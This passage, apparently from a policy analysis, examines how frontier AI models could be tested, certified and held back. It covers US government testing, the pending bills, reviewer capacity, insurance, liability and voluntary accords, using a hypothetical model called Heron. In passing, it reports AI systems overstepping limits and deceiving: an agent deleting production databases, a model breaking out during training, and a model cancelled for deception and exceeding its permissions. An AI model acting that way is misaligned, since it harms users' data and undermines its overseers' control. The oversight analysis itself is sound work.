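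The developer would then give CAISI access to Heron, perhaps with weakened safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and its agreements also cover assessment after release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026), which cites NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing takes place in classified environments. Officials could therefore compare Heron's answers about a nerve agent with a government laboratory's knowledge, which few private evaluators could lawfully do.

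CAISSI could then report privately to the developer, which could fix the problem, delay the launch, or release Heron unchanged. No federal law requires the developer to tell customers what the testers found.

A private warning can still be valuable, because a developer would usually rather hear about a flaw from CAISSI than from a victim, and testers may write more frankly when they don't expect journalists to read the report. But Heron's certifier can rely only on findings it can read. If the developer won't share the report, the certificate should state that CAISSI tested Heron and that the certifier doesn't know the result.

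### What the June order added

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second route for government testing, run mainly by national security agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

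If Heron's developer takes part, it can ask the government during development whether the model is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases Heron to other "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer ten. They count back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. Officials would get access to Heron first, followed perhaps by a power company and then everyone else. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or any other requirement for government permission before a release.

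Most of the order is about defending computer systems. For instance, it tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the repairs. If officials discover that Heron is very good at hacking, they may therefore warn software makers without asking the developer to delay the release. That is a sensible use of 30 days, but it isn't a finding that Heron is safe. The classified process also covers only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

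The agencies had the framework ready by early August. The White House did not plan to publish it and would share details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The threshold for covered models is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether models they were already developing would be covered.

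According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process productive. If another developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it refused to take part, passed easily or received a serious warning.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secrecy matters less than critics think, because nobody expects a test to certify a model as safe yet, and the practical benefit is the government's head start on new hacking tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good defence of the framework as an intelligence exercise, but it also means that customers should not treat participation as a safety credential.

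It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, but not the whole process. The White House could publish who reviews a model, which dangers they look for and what happens after a bad result, just as a driving examiner can publish the marking scheme without revealing the route.

The NSA's double role is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Because access lasts 30 days at most, the centres should probably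 review the tests in advance instead of joining each review.

### CAISSI's condition

CAISSI has a budget of only $10 million a year and has had trouble keeping a director. AP reported that a director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, is now also CAISSI's acting director.

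It has also stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on AI safety had stopped, and three months later AP still described the halt as unexplained. The lack of published research may harm a certification regime more than the small budget does, because other testers can't copy good methods or spot bad ones when only the developer sees the evaluation.

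CAISSI could publish a method for testing how safely AI agents act, and private evaluators could use it on Heron without any new law. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told AP that no standard method exists yet. Older tests check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. But an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to the right result, so testers need to examine every step.

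In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, AP described a looser arrangement, in which CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

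On a favourable reading, CAISSI needed a powerful sponsor. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Some observers told AP that proximity to the president could bring more attention and money. A tester with a worrying result about Heron might also reach someone with influence before the launch, instead of waiting for a memo to pass through two departments.

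Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Trump has promised not to hold the industry back, so his staff have a political reason to prefer good news about American models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees the move towards national security officials as a way to make decisions about model safety more secretive and less concerned with consumers and civil rights.

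Both readings are plausible, and outsiders could judge between them by watching what CAISSI publishes. If it starts publishing again, including results that American companies dislike, the move probably helped. So far the halt in publications favours the critics, but only weakly, since it began before the reported move.

CAISSI's purpose has also become less clear. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that developers have promised, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that CAISSI should do what the hired evaluators can't, mainly work with classified information.

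### More money in Britain, more power in China

UK AISI has about eight times CAISSI's budget, according to AP's figures, and produces more as a result. By its own count, it evaluated more than 30 frontier models in its first two years. It also still publishes studies, including one of the simulated supply-chain attacks by Astra. That study gave customers a specific reason for caution that they could not have got from CAISSI.

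However, the study appeared only after the launch. OpenAI may well have known the main results earlier, but UK AISI could not have made it delay the launch, whatever the results were. The institute also has no statutory right to see models, and it went 17 days without access in September. Its funding, eight times that of CAISI, has bought better testing and more publication, but no more power to block a release.

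In China, by contrast, rules on generative AI have since August 2023 required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company completes the filing before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the internet regulator can keep the service off the market until it does. More than 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

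Officials can handle so many filings partly because the companies do much of the testing. The issues officials must assess are also easier than those facing CAISSI. Technical guidance from 2024 told companies to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and required acceptable answers to 90% of them, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults or outdated facts, but not for instructions on spreading a disease.

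The guidance is mainly about content, including political content that the Chinese state wants to suppress. The rules also don't apply to a company that keeps its model for internal use, so they wouldn't have covered the kind of incident in which an OpenAI model broke out during training. The state can block a release, but a filing gives it little information about the dangers that frontier evaluators study. An American or British government that gained the power to block releases would have a similar problem, because it would still need a good test.

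### Who could block a release under the American bills

The US government can evidently stop a model when it is determined to. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The order of 2 June does not provide for such a suspension. The proposals now in circulation would specify who may order one, on what grounds, and whether anyone must examine the model first.

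OpenAI has proposed a federal framework titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In June the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary on it by Khan (2026). The commentary has the same title, which can make the framework hard to attribute.

| Proposal | Who reviews the model | How long they have | Who can block it | What happens at the deadline |
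|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order, already in force | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days | Nobody | The developer may release |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISSI; compulsory once it has the capacity | A period set by statute | Nobody | The developer may release without penalty |
| American AI Security Act | NSA; compulsory | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | NSA, in effect | The developer may release |
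| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | No review before release; reports at least every six months | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | None for a review; an emergency order lapses after 45 days at most unless a final order replaces it |
| Anthropic's draft, as Politico reported it | Registered private evaluators | Periodic evaluations | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No deadline reported |

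Only the American AI Security Act would give the government something like the power to block a release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Heron's developer would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before the first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The review would cover whether the model could help with serious hacking or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers can assist the government but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

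If the government misses its deadline, the release can go ahead anyway. The testing would also leave out Heron's conduct, such as deception and overstepping its permissions, which OpenAI gave as its reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's framework would make testing compulsory but leave every decision to the developer. CAISSI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan calls this a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She considers it workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit would undo the harm. The duty to publish still goes beyond what the June order requires, and Heron's certifier could at least read CAISSI's findings.

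Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, text of 22 July) would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

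The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its internal use or even its development. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Heron's developer on day 0. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by day 40 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on day 45, which leaves five days to issue a final order. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

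These powers are much stronger than a 30-day review, and they apply to models in training, as the events of 2026 suggest they should. But the government might not examine Heron before its release. For the Secretary to act, the verifier would have to notice the danger in time, and the danger would have to be imminent. If the verifier merely thought Heron's filters were inadequate, it could recommend changes and report the problem, but the developer could release Heron anyway.

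Anthropic's draft sets an even higher threshold. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It also looks weaker than Anthropic's June proposal, which Khan describes as modelled on aviation, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail their tests. Anthropic says the draft represents the June proposals.

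Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would prevent other officials from suspending a model on these grounds. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this restriction after its experience in June. The restriction also has a principled justification, because the FRONTIER Act would give a developer written reasons, a hearing and eventually access to a court, none of which it can count on when officials act without a set procedure. But if the Secretary were reluctant to act, a dangerous model could stay on the market, and no other part of the government could intervene.

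None of these bills was law in early December 2026. The American AI Security Act was with two House committees. The FRONTIER Act had become H.R. 9925. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws, whereas the July text would bar states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers, a ban that could affect much of what California is planning. Politico reported in October that Anthropic was still pitching its draft to lawmakers.

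Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce it again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers but Trump can still veto it.

### Twenty-four releases a year

A review deadline works only if there are enough people to meet it. In a hypothetical case, developers release 24 frontier models a year, each review takes one team four weeks, and the law allows 30 days.

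One team can complete at most 52 / 4 = 13 reviews a year. If a lack of response counts as approval, at least 11 of the 24 models ship without a review. Two teams can complete 26, which looks like enough.

Two teams can't always review every model in time, because releases cluster. If six developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish the first two reviews on day 28 and have only two days left for the other four. Those four models ship unreviewed, even though the teams may have had nothing to do the month before. The 30-day extension in the American AI Security Act would let the teams finish two more reviews by day 56, but the last two would still miss the deadline.

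Bunching doesn't need a conspiracy, or even a busy season. If the 24 models arrive at random through the year, the average workload is

a = 24 × 4 / 52 ≈ 1.85 teams

and a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges gives the chance that a new arrival finds both teams busy:

(a²/2) / (1 + a + a²/2) ≈ 0.37

So about nine of the 24 models would miss their review. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of teams. It leaves out the two spare days between a 28-day review and a 30-day limit, which would let the teams review less than one more model a year.

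| Teams | Most reviews possible in a year | Models that miss a review | Share of the time teams are busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | 65% |
| 2 | 26 | 9 | 58% |
| 3 | 39 | 4 or 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 52 | 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 65 | Fewer than 1 | 36% |

The agency needs five teams to review nearly everything, and they will be idle almost two-thirds of the time. A budget committee should keep all five, though it will be tempted to cut three. Staff could use the quiet weeks to retest models already on sale or check whether their own tests catch planted flaws. Real releases also probably cluster more than random ones, because companies time their launches around their competitors' launches.

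The agency could also save time by giving minor updates a short review and keeping the four-week review for new models. But somebody would have to decide which updates are minor, and developers would have a strong incentive to get their updates classified that way.

More money would help up to a point. Khan estimates that a House draft bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's present allocation. She expects expert staff and classified facilities to be the main constraints, more than computing power, since running a finished model takes much less of it than training one. Anyone able to lead a review team could earn far more at the companies under review.

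### When the deadline passes

The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's framework both let a developer release a model if the government is late. The alternative is automatic refusal, where the developer can't release the model until somebody has reviewed it. American drug regulation works this way, since a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

One argument for automatic approval is that it avoids delay. In the invented example, under a rule of automatic refusal with two teams, the average model would wait more than 11 weeks for its review to begin. With one team, the queue would grow by 11 models every year. Most of the delayed models would be safe, and some would help defenders find security flaws before criminals did.

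If release required a government test, an administration that disliked Heron's developer could also hold the model back by never testing it, without having to give a reason that a court could examine. This worry has a basis in Anthropic's history, because the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before it forced the suspension. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim.

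She objects that automatic approval makes the rule weakest when the agency is busiest. An administration that wanted no reviews could also cut the agency's staff without repealing the law, and models would still ship on schedule. Developers would gain from submitting at busy times or answering the reviewers' questions slowly.

Automatic refusal reverses these incentives, since a developer that needs a decision has strong reason to cooperate and to lobby for a well-funded agency. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviewers, largely because slow reviews were costing them sales. AI developers might accept a similar fee, as long as it didn't depend on the result.

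The choice between automatic approval and automatic refusal is important only if the agency is understaffed. With five teams, fewer than one model a year would ship unreviewed under automatic approval, and the average wait under automatic refusal would be less than a day. With too few teams, automatic approval exposes the public to untested models, while automatic refusal makes developers and their customers wait. CAISI is understaffed now, so Congress can't avoid the choice by promising to staff it better later.

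Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic approval. That seems right as a first step, but the bill must also specify what happens when the extension ends. If the developer's own tests put Heron well below every danger threshold, the model should ship at that point, with a public note that the government did not complete its review. If those tests put Heron at the highest level for hacking or weapons, a missed deadline should not permit general release. The developer could offer it to a small group of supervised users while the review continued, and could ask a court to order a decision if officials stalled.

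Open-weight models above a threshold should wait for the review in every case, because a late review could not undo their release. For all models, the 30-day clock should start only when the developer has handed over everything the reviewers need, and the agency should have a few days to say what is missing. Otherwise a developer could submit half the documents and wait out the 30 days, or an agency could delay the start by repeatedly asking for more documents.

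## How insurers, buyers and courts give a certificate consequences

A certificate still matters when no official can stop a release if somebody else's money or legal position depends on it. An insurer might refuse to cover companies that use an uncertified Heron, a bank might refuse to buy it, or a jury might think less of a developer that never had its model checked. American fire insurers used this kind of pressure to build a certification system, starting almost a century before OSHA began to recognise laboratories.

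### The fire insurers' laboratory

In 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the coming world's fair in Chicago. Its builders had run miles of electrical wiring close to walls of jute and plaster, and the insurers remembered the great fire of 1871. They sent for William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, and insured the fair partly because of his inspections, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories.

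Merrill's employer in Boston had turned down his idea of testing electrical equipment before it went on sale. After the fair, fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers backed the idea. According to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, he opened his laboratory in 1894 in one room above a fire patrol station, with $350 worth of equipment. In its first report, the laboratory confirmed that an asbestos paper was fireproof but rejected the claim that it was non-absorbent.

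The insurers cared because they paid for the fires. An insurer might have to pay for an entire building because of a faulty lamp socket, while the socket's maker lost only a few cents. The laboratory sent its favourable findings to insurers, who used them to judge risks, so property owners had a reason to want approved equipment and manufacturers had a reason to submit it. In 1906 the laboratory began to label individual products, and by 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month. The National Fire Protection Association built the test results into its model safety codes, and cities that adopted those codes made the insurers' preference law.

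In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the insurers and began to rely on manufacturers' fees, which gave it the same conflict of interest that AI auditors have now. It charged the same whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed at the time. Councils of outside experts also reviewed its findings. Many of these experts were insurance underwriters, so people who would lose money if a test was too lenient still had a say in the result.

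Insurers had a say only about the losses they insured, however. Underwriters Laboratories and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. It prevented fires, but breathing its fibres later proved deadly. An AI certificate designed around insurers' losses could similarly miss harms they don't cover.

### Fires and AI failures

In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, cite Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent for Illinois's audit law. They claim the sequence from a new technology to trusted measurement "never varies". But electrical fires suited Merrill's scheme unusually well because they were frequent, measurable and insurable.

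When losses are frequent, an insurer can check whether a safety label predicts fewer of them. Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 buildings with labelled wiring and 50,000 without, and in one year the first group has 50 electrical fires and the second has 100. The gap is too big to be luck, so the insurer can offer a discount for the label, provided the buildings are otherwise similar. Ordinary AI failures may become common enough for this kind of comparison. AI-related lawsuits rose nearly tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But by the time an insurer has a year of claims about Heron 1.0, the customers it insures may be using Heron 1.3. Insurers can't make the comparison for catastrophes, because there are no claims to count.

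Fire damage is fairly easy to measure, and an investigator can often trace the cause. AI losses can be just as visible, but their causes can be harder to trace. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases in nine seconds, using an access key with too many permissions. An insurer would have to decide how much of the loss to attribute to the model, the software around it and whoever issued the key.

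Finally, an insurer needs losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose 10,000 companies use Heron, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $400,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $40 million, and will almost never see more than 130. If one fault in Heron causes all the losses, the average is still $40 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $4 billion in about one year in 100. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

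### Insurance

Insurers can't put pressure on AI developers while they cover AI unintentionally, because an insurer that has never priced the risk has no reason to ask for a certificate. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

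Insurers are starting to exclude AI from general policies that had covered it by accident. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from a company's general liability policy. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, though their use has been limited so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers that exclusions would cause more disputes. The exclusions might still help certification, because a company that loses its accidental cover has to buy a policy written for AI, and the seller will want evidence about the system.

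The scheme closest to Merrill's comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. Certification can lead to insurance, which the voice-technology company ElevenLabs has obtained, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

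AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to the insurers behind it. A firm that earns a commission on every policy but bears few of the losses would still gain from certifying weak applicants.

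The cover available for AI is also small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells that much.

An insurer can justify only a small investigation for a small policy. If it sees a 2% chance of paying out the full $50 million, its expected loss is $1 million. An AAL-1 audit for $300,000 might be worth buying if it halved that risk, but an AAL-2 audit for more than $1 million would not be, even if it removed the risk. Fire insurers dealt with this problem by sharing one laboratory, and AI insurers could do the same.

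Buyers of AI insurance also have to match the policy to the certificate. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If Heron's developer updates the model, a customer could lose its coverage without knowing. Customers therefore have good reason to insist that the developer report changes, a requirement that an interim certifier can't easily enforce alone.

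Insurance can also discourage honesty. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover a company's directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the voluntary White House Accord. He meant this as a way to enforce the accord, but directors who fear losing their cover might prefer that staff not put safety problems in writing.

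### Large buyers

Many companies already enforce a private standard for software, SOC 2, by asking vendors for an auditor's report on their general controls before buying. AIUC markets its standard as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", and Zeltser thinks requests from buyers would be the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified.

SOC 2 also shows how buyers' pressure can fail. According to Zeltser, audit firms that compete for repeat business and promise a "fast and easy" process have threatened SOC 2's credibility. A purchasing department may check only that a report exists. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor could certify its simplest agent and sell a riskier one. Heron's buyers would therefore need to compare the version, tools and data on the certificate with the product in the contract.

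Governments can require their own suppliers to pass a safety check without regulating anyone else. The American government does this for cloud computing through FedRAMP, which requires cloud services to pass a security assessment before agencies entrust federal data to them. A similar rule for AI could quickly cover several frontier developers. But governments can also choose suppliers for political reasons instead of safety, and they can drop one abruptly, as the Pentagon did when it banned Anthropic in February 2026.

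A large buyer can write consequences into its contract. A bank that pays $10 million a year for Heron could negotiate the right to stop paying while the certificate is suspended, and to leave without penalty if the certifier withdraws it. A start-up usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, as Soder and Oueslati observed of small European companies, but small buyers could bargain together through a trade association. Buyers have no such power over an open-weight model that anyone can download for free, or over a model that the developer uses only internally.

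### Lawsuits

Insurers and buyers care about certificates partly because courts can make somebody pay for the harm an AI system causes. A company that never has to pay its victims has little reason to insure itself against their claims. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI argued that insurance probably won't work without liability, and criticised a draft report by California's working group on frontier AI for suggesting that insurance alone would be enough.

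Suppose Heron deletes a Californian customer's records and the customer sues for negligence. The customer must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer can't argue that Heron acted on its own, because California prohibits that defence, according to GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

A company facing a liability claim may be able to point to an audit. Under SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim. Mondaq reads this as a possible mitigating factor but calls the meaning unclear. The law also does not create liability solely because a company failed to follow a standard.

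BSA, the software trade association, complained that SB 813 doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how a court should tell whether it applies. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, and asked for a sentence stating that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The enacted text has no such sentence. Defensive audits would cost BSA's members money, but they are also the main way this part of the law could bring certifiers work. Few audits, if any, can benefit from it yet, because the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for auditors.

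An audit can hurt the developer as well. If the certifier warned that Heron might delete records and the developer launched it unchanged, the report would be the customer's best evidence. A developer that expects bad news might therefore choose a narrow audit or none.

Lawsuits are slow, and a victim has to identify the cause of the harm and find the money to sue. A business customer may have signed a contract that limits what it can recover. If the parties settle privately, other developers learn little about which precautions a court would have expected.

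### False statements

Consumer-protection law requires less proof of harm because it applies to what a company claims. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising before any victim sues. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing.

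Certificates make this kind of law more useful. A claim that a named certifier approved Heron 1.0 in October is easier to check than a claim that Heron is "safe". If the certificate has expired or covers another version, an advertisement that cites it is misleading. A public register of certificates would help customers, competitors and officials spot such claims.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or disclose them within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a developer that breaks these rules, makes a prohibited false statement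 or departs from its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for it.

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use it against OpenAI, alleging that the company had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI disputes this. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of developers. The group could publicise its complaint but could not take it to court under SB 53.

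The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is also small for a frontier developer. Amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly. S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to a private settlement of $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had copied, which is 1,500 times that maximum. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier bill that focused on developers' liability for harm and that Newsom vetoed.

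SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a developer that makes an honest mistake, but a developer could also cite a favourable audit as its reason for believing a false statement, so a weak audit might protect it better than no audit. Insurance may further reduce the consequences of a false statement. Jones Day (2026) notes that policies for directors and for cyber risks may cover investigations and shareholder claims over exaggerated AI capabilities.

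### Should a certificate protect the developer in court?

SB 813 began as a much better offer to developers. Its effect on lawsuits shrank as legislators amended it:

| Version | What certification or an audit would do | What it means for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give the developer civil immunity for harm | Little chance of compensation from the developer |
| May 2025 | Create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | The victim needs evidence strong enough to overcome the certificate |
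| Law of September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence | The court weighs the audit with everything else |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the first version, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the second.

Legal protection of this kind is called a safe harbour. It gives developers a reason to accept an audit, which costs money, takes engineers away from the launch and may produce embarrassing evidence. Protection from a billion-dollar lawsuit would be enough to persuade almost any developer.

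The objection to full immunity is that auditors make mistakes and victims would bear the resulting losses. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems were unsafe and the tests caught 70 of them. Suppose each unsafe system on the market causes $10 million of harm. Without audits, all 100 go on sale and cause $1 billion of harm, for which the developers are liable. With audits and full immunity, if the failed systems stay off the market, only 30 unsafe systems go on sale. Total harm falls by 70%, but the victims bear all of the remaining $300 million. If developers find auditors who catch only 30% of unsafe systems, the victims bear $700 million.

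Immunity would also make lenient auditors more attractive, because a developer would get the same protection from a bad audit as from a good one. Once certified, the developer would have less reason to look for problems the auditor had missed.

The early bill would not have protected intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The May 2025 version made protection conditional on steps such as fixing the problems that auditors found and protecting whistleblowers. Replacing immunity with a presumption also limited the protection, because a victim could then try to prove that the developer had been careless despite its certificate.

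A workable safe harbour would need a few more conditions. The protection should cover only the version and the risk that the certifier examined, so a certificate about hacking would not protect a developer whose model deleted records. It should end if the developer concealed evidence or ignored a later warning. Victims should also have another source of compensation, such as insurance that the developer must carry in exchange for the protection. California's final wording avoids most of the danger without these conditions, but it gives developers a much weaker reason to be audited.

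### Losses nobody can pay

All four channels work by making the developer, or somebody who deals with it, lose money. They stop working when the loss is larger than anyone can pay. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* the damage and *A* everything the developer owns, then its expected loss is

*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

which stops growing once *L* exceeds *A*. As Noema puts the problem, a company that is already facing bankruptcy has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

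Suppose Heron's developer is worth $20 billion and can buy a safety measure for $30 million. If the measure prevents ten ordinary losses of $5 million each, it saves the developer $50 million in damages and is worth buying. If it instead cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, it saves society $1 billion on average. But the developer can lose only the $20 billion it is worth, so the measure saves it only $20 million on average. A developer that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

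Insurers can't currently fill such a gap. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lenient certification for catastrophic risks might also go unnoticed for years, because there would be no regular small claims to expose it.

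Noema favours punitive damages, which would let courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still pay. If Heron escapes its controls and causes $10 million of damage, a court might find that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and add the expected loss of $100 million to the award. This would give the developer a reason to prevent near misses. But the court would have to estimate a probability that no current test can measure, and a catastrophe might happen without a smaller accident first.

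*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes ways to raise more money and improve incentives. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain catastrophic harms even if it took reasonable care, would make insurers concentrate on the technology instead of legal defences. Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors, who would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. If a developer couldn't pay all the compensation it owed, the rest of the industry could cover the remainder.

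The same work suggests an industry mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the frontier developers that would cover their catastrophic losses. Each member would pay for the others' mistakes and so, much like Merrill's fire insurers, would have a motive to demand good tests. Because the members would be competitors, they would need an outside laboratory to do the inspections without spreading trade secrets. Their incentive would also be limited by the size of the fund. If six developers each put in $10 billion, the fund would cover only 6% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

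## Voluntary accords, industry bodies and the hand-over to a regulator

Insurers, buyers and courts can penalize a developer for ignoring safety, but they can't write a standard for frontier models or set up the body that will enforce it. In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies offered to start this work themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a private standards body.

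### The Accord's four layers

The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Heron starts probing a hospital's computer network during training, each layer should catch a different failure.

| Layer | What it should catch | What could still get past it |
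|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on hacking, biological and chemical threats | Heron's probing of the network | Behaviour that the monitors don't recognise |
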